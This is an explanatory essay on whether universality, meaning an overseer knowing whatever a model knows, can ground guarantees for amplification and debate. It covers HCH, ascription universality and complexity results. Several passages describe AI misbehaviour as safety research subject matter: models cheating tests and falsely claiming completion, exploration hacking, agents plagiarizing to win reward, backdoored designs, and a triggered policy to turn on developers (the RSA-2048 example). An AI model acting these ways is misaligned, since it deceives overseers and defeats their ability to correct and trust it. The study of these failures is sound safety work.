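# Universality and the Verification of Guarantees for Amplification and Debate

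## Amplification, debate and what a guarantee would have to show

Amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems on tasks whose results people cannot judge unaided. Researchers then at OpenAI published the main papers on both in 2018. Under amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from many copies of the model, and the model then learns to give the combined answer by itself. Under debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge with less ability or time picks the winner. The overseer is the person whose judgment, alone or with AI help, supplies the training signal. Both methods depend on universality, the property that the overseer understands whatever the model understands. If the model has information that the overseer lacks, training may reward the model for exploiting that gap.

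### Where human feedback runs out

To train a model, a developer needs a signal of how good each output is. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go. A person can label a photograph, or say whether a simulated car drives well. But no single person can take in everything relevant to designing a city's transit system, and waiting to see how the system performs takes about ten years per data point. The paper calls such tasks "beyond human scale".

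Developers who lack a good signal for their real goal tend to use a proxy, such as user-reported satisfaction. The proxy may track the goal well enough until a model optimizes hard for it. A model can maximize reported satisfaction by keeping up false appearances or by manipulating users into giving high ratings.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety research has the same difficulty. Much of that research consists of what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criterion of success and on which human judgment goes wrong systematically. An example is deciding how much experiments on weak models tell us about a stronger one. If a developer trains a model on human approval for such work, the errors that survive are mostly the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

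AI models already cheat and make false claims on work that people can still check. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic and OpenAI on impossible coding tasks, where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Such lies are easy to catch because the tasks are known to have no solution. AI agents have also begun to do alignment research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools, and warns that its results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, which is the kind of work amplification and debate are meant for.

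### One cycle of amplification

Suppose the question is which of two transit designs is better. A person, H, has access to a model, X, which is not yet good enough to answer. One cycle goes like this:

1. Split. H breaks the question into easier ones: which design is more useful, which costs less, what could go wrong with each.
2. Answer. A separate copy of X answers each subquestion.
3. Combine. H reads the answers and decides. This takes value judgments as well as facts, since somebody has to weigh lower costs against worse service for some riders.
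4. Distil. The developer trains X to predict H's final answer straight from the original question, without the splitting.
5. Repeat. The improved X takes over as H's assistant.

Christiano and colleagues write Amplify(H, X) for the person H working with copies of the model X. Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, gives the loop in one line of pseudocode: A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)), where A is the model. The model can start out random. H then ignores its useless answers and works alone, and the model learns the simple answers that H can give without help. With those answers available, H can handle slightly harder questions, and the process repeats.

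One of the toy problems in the 2018 paper makes the gain per round easy to see. The model gets a rule σ that shuffles up to 64 items and has to say where an item x lands after k applications of the rule. H, here a short program standing in for a person, can look up a single application and knows one trick:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))$$

with one extra application when the number is odd. Alone, H manages two or three applications. Once X has learned those, H with two calls to X can do four to seven. The next round reaches fifteen, then 31, then 63. (In the real training run these stages overlap.) H never learns a new trick, and the reach of the combined system doubles each time anyway.

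Questions about transit systems do not split so neatly into subquestions, but Christiano and colleagues point out that the split need not be efficient. If ten copies of the model X working together do 10% better than one copy, X can still learn from the group. To reduce the human time needed, they also train a second model to imitate how the human H chooses subquestions and combines the answers. They expect this to take much less data than learning whole tasks from an expert.

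Distillation makes the scheme fast, but it also makes a guarantee difficult. The distilled model answers in one pass, without the tree of subquestions, and may reach its answer in a way that has nothing in common with the steps H followed. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, therefore proposes audits. The distilled model should be stronger than the old X but much weaker than the amplified system, so the amplified system can examine the model's reasons at random intervals and penalize it heavily for anything subversive. The FAQ concedes that the reasons a model gives are not guaranteed to match the computation that produced its answer.

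If H always consults two copies and distillation is perfect, the amplified system grows quickly. The first round yields a model that imitates one person, the second a model that imitates a person with two assistants, and the nth a model that imitates a team of $2^n - 1$ people. After twenty rounds, the team has over a million. Christiano calls the limit of this process HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers questions with access to a machine that answers exactly as that person would, given access to the same machine. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, the model M for which M = Amplify(H, M), and adds that training would reach it only with unlimited data, an infinitely large model and unlimited time. Nobody will build HCH, then, but it is useful as a target because if HCH itself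 would give bad answers, imitating it better will not help.

A real system needs a finite version of HCH. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from the non-profit Ought, limits the whole tree of people to n calls in total and treats HCH as the case where n has no bound. Ought would like a guarantee that, for every task and every achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of computation is enough to reach that quality.

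### One debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) defines debate as a zero-sum game between two models, in which whatever one gains the other loses. Both models see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

Judging long contracts is a natural use of debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) takes up an example from earlier work on debate, in which a language model drafts such contracts. To label a single draft as good or bad, a person would have to read every passage carefully. Suppose the question is whether a 300-page supply contract contains a clause that would harm the buyer. One model, Alice, answers no. The other, Bob, answers yes and shows the judge a clause that lets the supplier change prices on thirty days'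 notice. Alice replies with a schedule near the end that caps any increase at 2% a year. Bob replies with a line from the definitions, under which that schedule lapses after the first year. Alice has no reply and resigns. The judge has read three short passages out of 300 pages, and the training step rewards Bob.

The debaters show the judge the actual text because debate works only if the revealed material cannot be a lie. The exchange also continues after the judge first feels sure, since the judge might have sided with Bob after Bob's opening and with Alice after the schedule. It ends when one side does not expect any further statement to change the judge's mind. The debaters also follow one line of argument. If Bob had dropped the price clause halfway and complained about delivery dates, Bob would have lost, even though both complaints might have merit. The full case for or against the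 contract is a large tree of points and counterpoints, and the judge sees a single path through it. Irving and colleagues argue that one path is good evidence about the whole tree, provided that strong players on both sides chose it.

Now suppose the contract contains no harmful clause. No single passage can prove that the others are harmless. The judge believes Alice only because Bob, who stood to gain from finding a harmful clause, found nothing that survived a reply, so the verdict is as reliable as Bob's search. Chen and colleagues object on this ground that debate needs two equally capable models, properly motivated to oppose each other, with one of them truthful, and that real systems may not meet these conditions. Irving and colleagues base their case on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Some theory supports this claim, by analogy with results on what a weak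 judge can settle when both debaters play perfectly, but Irving and colleagues say it is an empirical question in any particular setting.

Debate and amplification differ mainly in who answers the subquestions. In amplification, an independent copy of the model with no stake in the overall answer does so, whereas in debate one of the two contestants does.

### Three claims

To guarantee that either method yields a trustworthy model, a developer would have to establish three things:

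1. The overseer knows enough to tell good answers from bad ones.
2. Training produces a model that satisfies the overseer on the inputs it sees in training.
3. The model goes on satisfying the overseer on inputs it has not seen.

Universality concerns only the overseer's knowledge. Christiano opens *Towards formalizing universality* by asking whether large enough teams of people can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning, or whether some reasoning works but is beyond human understanding. If the first is true, the judge of the contract debate can in principle come to know whatever the models know about the contract. Training could still go wrong, and so could the model's behaviour afterwards.

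During training, Bob might never try the argument from the definitions section. Alice's false "no" then wins, and the reward goes to the wrong model, although the judge would have recognized the harm at once if anyone had pointed to it. In exploration hacking, a model avoids a strategy that would earn high reward, so that training cannot reinforce it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) list several ideas for ruling this out but say that they do not currently know how to do so robustly.

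New inputs are a problem because the methods skip oversight after training, which is also what makes them practical to use. Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, the developer can take the model's answer without running the debate. A distilled model likewise answers without consulting the overseer. So the overseer might never see a bad answer about an unfamiliar kind of contract, even if it could have recognized the answer as bad.

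Hubinger similarly distinguishes outer alignment, which asks whether we would like a model that pursued the training objective, from inner alignment, which asks whether training produces such a model. Universality mostly concerns outer alignment, though it helps a little with inner alignment because a well-informed overseer can also inspect the model during training. Hubinger doubts that having a stronger overseer is enough, because hiding deception may be easier than finding it, in which case a weaker model could deceive a stronger overseer.

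Buhl and colleagues divide the problem in much the same way for an AI research agent that works inside an AI company. They need to show that the agent has learned to play the debate game nearly as well as possible, that agents that play this well make few mistakes, and that the error rate stays low after deployment. The remaining mistakes must also be tolerable in the setting where the agent works. They do not think anyone could make a strong argument of this form today.

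### Proofs, bounds and inductive arguments

People use the word "guarantee" for arguments of very different strength. The strongest is a proof, which covers every input that meets its assumptions, including inputs an adversary picks. Much of the work on debate borrows from the theory of interactive proofs, where soundness means that a verifier rejects a false statement with high probability. That probability comes from the verifier's own random choices, so a cheating model cannot avoid rejection by finding an unusual input. Chen and colleagues separate statistical soundness, which holds against cheaters with unlimited computing power, from computational soundness, which holds only against cheaters with realistic limits. Both are proved mathematically, despite the word "statistical".

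A proof's guarantee covers only cases that meet its assumptions. Some of the protocols that Chen and colleagues construct need only one model and no opponent, provided that the final verdict would stay the same if a small fraction ε of the human judgments behind it were wrong. The most efficient of these protocols makes on the order of 1/ε checks against human judgment. But the theorem doesn't apply to the question about the supply contract, because one harmful clause among thousands of harmless ones decides the answer, which breaks the condition.

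A statistical bound is weaker because it only limits how often a model errs over some distribution of inputs. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 contracts drawn at random, its error rate on contracts from the same source is below about one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. That still allows a thousand failures in a million contracts, and the bound no longer applies once the contracts come from a different source. Retraining during use can address some of this. Buhl and colleagues cite a result for the case where a single decision can cause a loss of at most d and the developer retrains after a delay k. With a perfect training objective, the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, stays within the order of $dk\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per decision shrinks as T grows. The result gives little assurance if one decision can do irreparable harm, because d is then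 enormous.

The original case for amplification had the form of a mathematical induction, but its steps were not proved. Its premises are that the first model is aligned, meaning that it tries to help its overseer, and that if a model is aligned, so are the amplified system made from it and the model distilled from that system. Cotra lists the preservation of alignment in both steps among the conditions that seem necessary, though likely not sufficient. The reliability of the conclusion depends on the number of rounds. If each round preserved alignment with 99% probability, independently of the others, the chance that alignment would survive a hundred rounds would be about 37%.

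The FAQ on Christiano's agenda responds to this worry by proposing corrigibility as the property to preserve. Corrigibility here is roughly a model's caution about whether it is really helping, and its readiness to check with its overseer. Christiano expects a somewhat corrigible model to prefer becoming more corrigible, which would make errors shrink from round to round. The FAQ describes this as a strong intuition that needs more research. Critics of the induction have raised two problems that the intuition does not obviously solve. A model may behave well only because it is too weak to do otherwise, in which case its good behaviour is little evidence of how its stronger successor will behave. An overseer with no bad intentions and good average accuracy may also fail to detect a rare flaw that distillation introduced.

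Plans to automate alignment research have the same structure, in that one generation of agents provides the evidence that the next is safe. Buhl and colleagues hope that several independent arguments could together make a decent case even if each has flaws. Bowkis and colleagues, writing a year later with three of the same researchers, are less hopeful that the arguments would be independent. Agents that share weights and training data will tend to make the same mistakes, so ten studies that agree may provide little more evidence than one. Bowkis and colleagues think debate and related methods do not yet have a good way to combine such correlated evidence.

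## What universality means and what it would guarantee

Proving or testing universality first requires defining what it means for a computation to understand something, and when one system understands more than another. Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (January 2019) attempts to define both. He called the result ascription universality, choosing an awkward name to show that the definition was preliminary and to save "universality" for a better one.

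Other writers use "universality" for different ideas. Interpretability researchers use it for the hypothesis that different neural networks learn the same features. The physicist David Deutsch's sense, in *The Beginning of Infinity*, is easier to confuse with Christiano's. Deutsch means the jump from a limited repertoire to one that covers everything of its kind. Charles Babbage made such a jump when he went from a machine that calculated tables to the design of the Analytical Engine, which would have been able to carry out any computation. A universal computer can run any program, including an AI model that designs computers with hidden flaws. It would then reproduce every flawed design without ever stating in English that the design is flawed, so an overseer with only that ability would be useless.

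### Ascribing beliefs to a computation

The definition compares an overseer, A, with a computation, C. A is a question-answering system, such as a debate together with its judge, or a person amplified by many copies of a model. C could be anything from a chess program to the whole process of training a neural network.

Christiano finds out what A believes by asking it. He fixes a language, such as English with arbitrarily long compound terms, and treats A's answers as its beliefs. If A replies "probably, though it's hard to be sure" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes, then that is what A believes. This definition is enough for a developer who relies on A for a training signal, because the developer can use only what A reports. It would be a poor general account of belief, since it goes wrong for anyone who speaks only Spanish or who lies.

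Asking is not enough for C, which may not answer questions at all, or may answer them and hide something. Christiano lists several ways in which an outsider could ascribe beliefs to C:

- Treat C's outputs as answers in some code. Either take them literally or work out what beliefs about hidden facts would explain them.
- Assume that C is trying to achieve something and infer what it must believe. From a chess program's moves, one might conclude that it believes Black wins a certain line, or that it values a pawn at three tempi (a tempo is one move's worth of time).
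- Consider how C would have behaved if the facts had been different. If C outputs 1 for the number 113327, but would have output 0 had that number been composite, then in some sense C knows that it is prime. Christiano is unsure whether anyone can make this precise, because it involves supposing a mathematical truth to be false.
- Apply any of these methods to a part of C. If a subroutine arranges data in memory efficiently, one can ascribe beliefs to it about how the rest of the program will use the data.

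These procedures only define what A has to compete with, and nobody is meant to run them on a real network. Christiano does not choose among them, because he doubts there is a unique answer even to what a particular person "really" believes. For example, one can interpret a chess program as trying to win and infer its beliefs about chess, or interpret it as trying to pass for a human player and infer its beliefs about people. A has to do better than the beliefs inferred under every reasonable interpretation.

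### When one set of beliefs dominates another

No overseer could satisfy a definition of "A knows more than C" that required A's belief about every quantity to be more accurate than C's. Suppose two doctors agree about a healthy patient until one of them sees a false positive test result. That doctor now has strictly more evidence but a less accurate opinion of this patient's health. Over thousands of questions, even a far better-informed overseer will sometimes be unlucky in this way.

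Christiano instead compares A and C from the viewpoint of some third party, such as the developer. Write $E$ for the expectations of the viewpoint, $E_1$ for those of A, and $E_2$ for a set of beliefs ascribed to C. So $E_1[X]$ is A's estimate of a quantity X. (For a yes-or-no question, X is 1 or 0 and the estimate is a probability.) Then $E_1$ dominates $E_2$, from the viewpoint $E$, if for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ

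$$E[X \mid \Phi(E_1, E_2)] = E[E_1[X] \mid \Phi(E_1, E_2)]$$

Here Φ is information about what A and C believe, for instance that C considers some event unlikely. The left side is the viewpoint's best estimate of X given Φ, and the right side is its best estimate of A's answer given Φ. Dominance means the two are always equal. If C's beliefs contained anything useful that A had missed, some choice of Φ would make the two sides differ.

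For example, let the question be whether a proposed computer design is secure. A gives every design a 0.7 chance. C gives half the designs 0.2 and the other half 0.9, and the viewpoint's expectations are as follows:

| C's answer | Share of designs | Designs that are in fact secure | A's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 55% | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 50% | 85% | 0.7 |

Overall, 70% of the designs are secure, so A is calibrated on average. With no information about C, both sides of the equation equal 0.7. But if Φ is "C's answer is below 0.5", the left side falls to 0.55 while the right side stays at 0.7, so A does not dominate C.

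C forecasts less accurately than A. Its answers are too extreme in both directions, and its average squared error is 0.25, against 0.21 for A. But C distinguishes more secure designs from less secure ones, and A does not. If C were an AI model that submitted only the designs it rated at 0.2, A would still rate them at 0.7, even though the share of insecure designs would have risen from 30% to 45%. To pass this test, A would have to answer 0.55 where C answers 0.2, and 0.85 elsewhere. A would still disagree with C about every design, but it would have taken into account all the information in C's answers.

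Christiano calls a property "nice" if, roughly, it is simple to define and open in the product topology. Openness means that if the property holds, one can confirm it by checking finitely many estimates to finite precision, as with "C's answer is below 0.5". Some such restriction is necessary because X may be about A itself. For example, let X be 1 if A's estimate of X is below one half, and 0 otherwise. Then any estimate A gives is off by at least one half. Christiano acknowledges that such quantities make the definition tricky, and he is not certain that the formula is exactly right.

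Whether A dominates C also depends on how C arrives at its beliefs. In a January 2020 issue of the Alignment Newsletter about universality, Rohin Shah gives the example of two tiny programs, one asserting that P = NP and the other that P ≠ NP. These are the two possible answers to an open problem about what computers can do efficiently. One program must be right, but there is no reason to trust either from the viewpoint in question, so A does not have to match the one that happens to be right. For the same reason, a program that works out an estimate may be trustworthy from that viewpoint while one that contains the same estimate as a hard-coded guess is not.

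This does not let A ignore a trick just because nobody understands it. Suppose C searches through simple programs until it finds one that labels a set of training images correctly, then runs that program on a new image. Nobody may understand the program, but its success on the training images is still a good reason to expect that it has picked up something true about the new image, perhaps that the image contains a curve typical of dogs. So A has to know about the curve too, and it would be much harder for A to know what some other kinds of learned reasoning pick up.

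### An overseer for each computation

However capable A is, somebody can write a computation with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore defines universality for a family of overseers, A[C], with one for each computation C. The family is ascription universal if, for every C, A[C] dominates the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C. He would like A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, much as a universal Turing machine can run any other machine's program with a modest slowdown. In particular, he considers max-HCH, a version of HCH with perfect optimization, and hopes that for some constant k, a system with budget kn dominates one with budget n.

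In the idealized case, the overseer depends only on the complexity of C. For instance, a debate of n rounds between perfect players might dominate every fast computation with n − 1 rounds of alternation, meaning switches between "some move works" and "it works against every reply". Dominating all of these computations is still a lot to ask. In Shah's example, one system studies the risk from AI through fixed-point theorems, another through neural networks, and a third by predicting how democracies will respond. The overseer has to compete with everything they justifiably conclude. Shah thinks the assumption of perfect optimization makes this more plausible, because ideal debaters are certain to find the most important consideration and then only have to present it properly, though that may be difficult if C's knowledge is not in anything like English.

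In the practical case, the overseer also gets C itself as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, the debaters might share the network's weights and activations throughout training, or refer to individual examples in its data. Christiano does not expect any practical scheme to be universal unless its idealized counterpart is. He therefore asks separately whether the procedure would be universal with perfect optimization, and whether weight sharing and interpretability are good enough to solve the optimization problems that remain in real training. In 2019 he thought none of the practical schemes he listed was likely to be universal without some additional mechanism.

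### How knowledge would become safety

Informed oversight is the problem of rewarding a model properly when it may have information about its own action that the overseer lacks. *Informed oversight*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes the problem for a strong overseer who rewards a weaker agent and wants to maximize some utility function U. The reward must be an "efficient estimate" of U relative to the agent, which means roughly that the agent cannot predict where the reward is wrong. Even an overseer smarter than the agent can fail to provide such a reward. In the usual example, an agent asked to write original fiction plagiarizes passages from an obscure book. The agent needs only that one book, but detecting the plagiarism may require searching all books, so a brilliant critic could still reward the agent for originality.

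One remedy in *Informed oversight* is to let the overseer see the agent's thought processes, but then the overseer has to understand how the agent's mind is built. Christiano has also suggested training the agent to explain its actions, with a reward that adds the overseer's evaluation to a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this goes wrong when a good explanation lowers the evaluation. For example, the plagiarizing agent would lose the overseer's approval if it honestly explained where the passages came from.

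If the overseer were universal, it would know about the copying because the agent knows. Christiano's own post "Informed oversight" turns this into a semi-formal argument, which Shah summarizes in the Alignment Newsletter. With $E_1$ for the overseer's expectations, it goes like this:

1. The overseer rewards each action $a$ with its own estimate of the action's true value, $E_1[U(a)]$.
2. The agent always takes the action with the higher reward. So if it takes $a_1$ over $a_2$, then $E_1[U(a_1) - U(a_2)]$ is positive.
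3. The overseer dominates the agent. So the viewpoint, too, expects $a_1$ to be better than $a_2$, whatever it learns about the agent's beliefs.

Only the last step uses universality. An example from the discussion under *Towards formalizing universality* shows how much it assumes. C proposes a design for a computer with a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take over the machine. Suppose the viewpoint learns that the overseer rates the design safe and that C expects an attacker to get in. If the overseer is an ordinary engineer, most people would side with C, so the engineer does not dominate C. If A[C] does dominate C, the viewpoint sides with A[C] even here, because it is confident that A[C] would have known about any backdoor that C had good reason to think would work. The same applies if the design exploits a predictable flaw in the overseer's reasoning, such as undue optimism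 about certain kinds of project, because A[C] would know about that flaw too.

This means that C has no expected advantage, which is not the same as a low probability of failure. If C is pursuing a harmful aim and the overseer cannot tell, that aim is no evidence that anything bad will happen. C can still succeed by luck if it makes an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be true. Somebody who tries enough computations will eventually find one that fools the overseer in this way. Christiano therefore counts the search as part of C, so that the overseer has to dominate the whole selection process.

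The argument also assumes that the agent always takes the action with the higher reward, so it does not cover inputs unlike those in training. Shah's example is an agent whose policy is to behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published product of two very large primes. Nothing in training reveals this policy. A universal overseer might not detect it either, because it could know everything the agent knows now and still not know what the agent will do later. The agent itself probably does not "know" that it will turn on its developer. Christiano therefore treats worst-case guarantees as a separate problem, for which he proposes searching for conditions under which the model would misbehave.

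The post "Universality and model-based RL" applies the idea to systems that learn a model of the world and a utility function separately, then plan with a standard search algorithm. Some candidate world models may be malicious, predicting well only to gain influence over the plan. According to Shah's summary, a universal HCH could help in two ways. It could screen out malicious models, because it would have access to any information a model has about its own goals. Or it could supply better prior probabilities than the malicious models use, so their predictions would be worse and they would lose influence.

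The utility function also has to identify what matters in the world model. If the model is a detailed physical simulation, this means locating the people in it and determining whether they are happy. Universality is at least necessary for this, since any fact the model knows may affect the value of a plan. The definition does not settle whether a simulation of atoms "knows" that the people are happy, so it is unclear whether universality is also sufficient.

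HCH itself could also go wrong. In a large enough tree of people, ideas that spread well could displace ideas that are true. "Universality and consequentialism within HCH" proposes that HCH check its own work. Filtered-HCH computes an answer as HCH would, but before returning it, passes a transcript of the computation to a function called Filter. Filter uses filtered-HCH to find the best argument that the transcript is problematic, then to judge whether it is, given that argument. Filter runs this check three times and takes the majority verdict. If the majority finds a problem, filtered-HCH returns an error symbol instead of the answer. A malicious pattern trying to break HCH would be using information about why the attempt might work, so a universal checker would have that information too.

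Suppose that each HCH computation becomes malicious with probability ε, independently of its input and of other computations, and that the checker needs k times the budget. Each check then fails with probability about kε, and the chance that two of three fail is on the order of k²ε². If ε is one in a million and k is 100, a malicious computation gets through about once in a hundred million attempts, compared with once in a million without the filter. The filter helps only while k²ε is well below 1 and failures are independent. If a particular input reliably corrupts the people who read it, a majority vote among three corrupted checks does not help. Christiano's post also gives an argument for this harder case, but Shah writes that he does not really understand it.

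Universality also matters for competitiveness, which is whether a safe system can perform as well as an unsafe one. A cautious overseer could block every action whose good consequences it cannot foresee. This would stop the backdoor, but also an excellent design that works for reasons only C understands, so C would have no incentive to use that knowledge. A universal overseer can foresee whatever C can, so it can reward the excellent design too. It might even replace C, since it would know why C's strategy works and could carry it out itself. But the overseer may be much slower than C, which is why Christiano wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, and why amplification needs distillation.

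### Objections to the definition

Christiano calls the word "reasonable" the biggest source of informality in his definition. His rule of thumb is that the procedure for ascribing beliefs must not itself do the hard work. Shah illustrates this with a program that answers "Yes" to every question, including whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. It would be unreasonable to conclude from this answer that the program knows the theorem is true.

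Christiano does not think that absurd ascriptions of belief do any harm. One could claim that an addition routine has beliefs about which operations please God, but these are easy to dominate, because nothing the routine does would make them accurate. This argument helps less with a program that simulates, atom by atom, a room with two people in it. Getting from the positions of the atoms to "she is lying to him" takes considerable work. A has to know that she is lying if that work counts as the program's, but not if it counts as the interpreter's. Christiano assumes, for the sake of argument, that some reasonable procedure would count it as the program's.

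It also matters which computation the overseer has to dominate. In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Hubinger (2019) imagines a deceptive system and a lookup table that stores all of its outputs. The table takes the same deceptive actions without any hidden reasoning, so an overseer who looked only at internal reasoning would judge it safe. Distillation could produce something similar in a real system, with harmful responses built in by a powerful process that no longer shows in the result. Christiano replied that the table is easy to dominate, and that the overseer should instead have to dominate the training process that produced it. Shah drew the same conclusion. This fixes the definition but makes it harder to satisfy, because complete transparency about a finished network might not be enough.

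Hubinger also describes universality as a kind of honesty, in which a system's explicit beliefs contain as much information as any other way of ascribing beliefs to it. This version concerns only one system, whereas *Towards formalizing universality* compares two. *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* (2019), a reader's question, offers a counterexample. A light-sensitive streetlight is perfectly honest in Hubinger's sense, since it turns on when it is dark and has no other beliefs, but it could not oversee anything. The reader's best guess was that the honesty definition describes the overseen system. This seems sensible, because if C states everything it knows, an overseer that understands the statements has much less left to find. Christiano thought Hubinger's version was probably the better approach in the long run, though harder to use in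 the arguments about lookup tables.

A more basic doubt is whether anyone can infer beliefs from behaviour at all. Stuart Armstrong had argued that preferences cannot in general be inferred this way, and he raised the same problem for beliefs in the discussion under Christiano's post. Suppose a chess program gives away its queen. It may be trying to win and believe that the sacrifice works, or trying to lose and believe, correctly, that the sacrifice is a blunder. On Armstrong's view, anyone who picks one reading is prescribing the program's beliefs rather than discovering them.

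Christiano's reply to another reader partly answers Armstrong's problem. He requires A to dominate the beliefs that come out of every reasonable reading of C, and he does not assume there is a fact of the matter about what a system believes. Ambiguity then makes A's task harder but does not make the definition meaningless. The readings can also draw on C's code, memory and training, which narrows them down more than outputs alone would. However, Christiano does not define "reasonable", so Armstrong's problem remains because somebody still has to decide which readings qualify.

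Other objections concern the viewpoint from which an assistant is judged universal. If engineers at Google show that an assistant is universal from their own viewpoint, they have shown that they themselves expect it to serve its users well. The users may disagree because their beliefs differ. Christiano finds this no more troubling than with any other product, and notes that the engineers could build the assistant to defer to its users. One could also object that nobody's expectation is enough. He answers that people worry about AI because they have reasons to expect harm, so a technique that removes those reasons has dealt with the problem that motivated the work. Harm may still happen, and people should keep looking for new reasons to expect it.

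This answer is more convincing than it first sounds, because the viewpoint must keep trusting A after learning any finite set of facts about what A and C believe. But the viewpoint could still trust A for bad reasons. Shah observes in the Alignment Newsletter that the definition allows an overseer whose arguments are convincing but invalid. If perfect optimization selects the argument that people find most persuasive, they may trust the result over everything C believes and still be wrong. Shah tentatively thinks Christiano hopes to avoid this by showing the people in the system only a small, safe range of inputs and by filtering their work.

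But restricting what people see creates a further problem, because the overseer has to know every fact that the viewpoint includes. Let Φ be the information that A's answer about X is close to some number y. The right side of the equation is then close to y, so the left side must be too. The viewpoint therefore has to adopt A's answer on every question, including questions unrelated to C. If the developer has just thought of a random number, A has to know it. Christiano could consider a debate universal with himself as judge, but with a different judge only if he believed that person knew everything he knew.

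One reader suggested a weaker condition:

$$E[X \mid E_1[X]] = E[X \mid E_1[X], \Phi(E_1, E_2)]$$

This condition requires A's answer to be informative enough that, once the viewpoint has heard it, nothing else about A's or C's beliefs would change the viewpoint's estimate. The answer doesn't have to be right. This resolves the random number case, since neither A nor C has any information about the number. But a reply in the same discussion gave a case where the condition still fails. Suppose A knows that one quantity is 10 and another is 30. X is equal to one of them, and only the viewpoint knows that it is the larger. A answers 20, the average. If the viewpoint then learns that A believes the larger quantity is 30, it changes its estimate of X to 30. A has missed nothing that C knows, and fails only because it lacks a fact that the viewpoint has.

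This is awkward for a scheme that restricts people's inputs for safety. People have some knowledge that they can use only when they see a lot of material at once, and the restricted system loses it. The system can then be universal only from a less informed viewpoint than that of its developers. Christiano considers a proof that someone who knew little chemistry would expect good results from a certain AI. He would find the proof reassuring on the whole, although it could miss a disaster that any chemist would foresee. He also thinks that a satisfactory theory would not produce such a strange result. He blames his own definition and hopes to replace it with one that says when a belief is justified, without relying on a viewpoint. Philosophers have worked on that question at length, but in his opinion they have not got far enough for this purpose.

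### What a verifier should check

Given these gaps, it may be best to treat universality as an open theoretical problem, with Christiano's formula as a partial solution. The task is then to define "knows everything that C knows" in a way that fits the examples and is precise enough to check. Formal verification can prove that a network has a stated property, and interpretability can extract information from a network's weights. Neither method specifies which property or information would make an overseer's approval trustworthy, but a good definition of universality would.

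A verifier would have to establish that the overseer has the facts that the network, or the process that trained it, has picked up and could act on. This would require less than a full understanding of the network. For example, someone who fits a straight line to data with standard software hasn't worked out the coefficients by hand, but the line probably contains no facts about the world that the person lacks. We can't safely assume this for a large network, and researchers working on eliciting latent knowledge look for ways to get a network to report the facts it has learned.

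*Universality and the “Filter”* (2021) tries to make the property more precise by removing the word "belief". The post objects that Christiano uses the word in several senses, all different from its ordinary meaning. It replaces the word with "action-shaping intelligible information", a list of plain statements, such as "the sky is blue", that are part of a system's input and determine which actions it takes. For the backdoored computer, the list would include the fact that a certain circuit lets an attacker in, if that fact affected the design that C produced. This is closer to something a verifier could test, because one can change a fact in the input and see whether the actions change. But the list must exclude facts that are in the input and make no difference, which requires a theory of what causes a system's actions, and the post does not provide one.

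## Can small pieces of human reasoning add up to any reasoning?

A computer needs very few kinds of operation. The Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, has a long tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules such as "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move right and go to state 5". Some Turing machines are universal, which means they can run any program written on their tape. A person can follow one of these rules in a few seconds without knowing what the program is for. So a large enough team, in which each member applies one rule and passes the tape on, can run any program, including a trained neural network.

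Small pieces of human work can therefore add up to any computation. Universality in Christiano's sense also requires the team to know whatever the computation can be said to know.

### What a tree of people can compute

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Hubinger works out the hardest problems that HCH could solve. He models the person as a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The models the person consults can be arbitrarily powerful. A training scheme "accesses" a class of problems if, for each problem in the class, the person has a strategy under which any perfectly trained model answers correctly. The person need not be able to check the answers, and trusts them only because the model is optimal.

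In Hubinger's first strategy, each person applies one rule of a Turing machine and sends the new tape to a copy of themselves, who applies the next rule. The tape has to fit into a message that a person can read, so this strategy covers PSPACE, the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Debate with optimal players reaches the same class.

A few days later, in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, Hubinger got further by not sending the tape. A person asks a copy for the machine's state after step i, or for the symbol in one cell. The copy asks other copies for the state after step i − 1 and for one or two symbols near the head, then applies a single rule. The questions stay short even when the computation is very long, since step number $2^{1000}$ takes only 302 digits to write. HCH can then solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time.

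This is "weak" HCH, in which people exchange ordinary text. In "strong" HCH, messages can also contain pointers, which are references to stored text that the reader can open a little at a time. The tape can then be any length, and HCH can answer every yes-or-no question that some program can answer in finite time.

These results are lower bounds on what an optimal model could do, and they ignore how much computation it would need. In the EXP strategy, each question about one step leads to more questions about the previous step. Unless the copies share answers, reaching step 100 takes more than $2^{100}$ questions, or about $10^{30}$. One reader objected that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, the polynomial-time class, so no real model will be the optimal one in the proofs. If so, safety arguments that assume an optimal model don't apply to the model a developer gets.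 Hubinger accepted that developers need guarantees that hold for models that aren't optimal.

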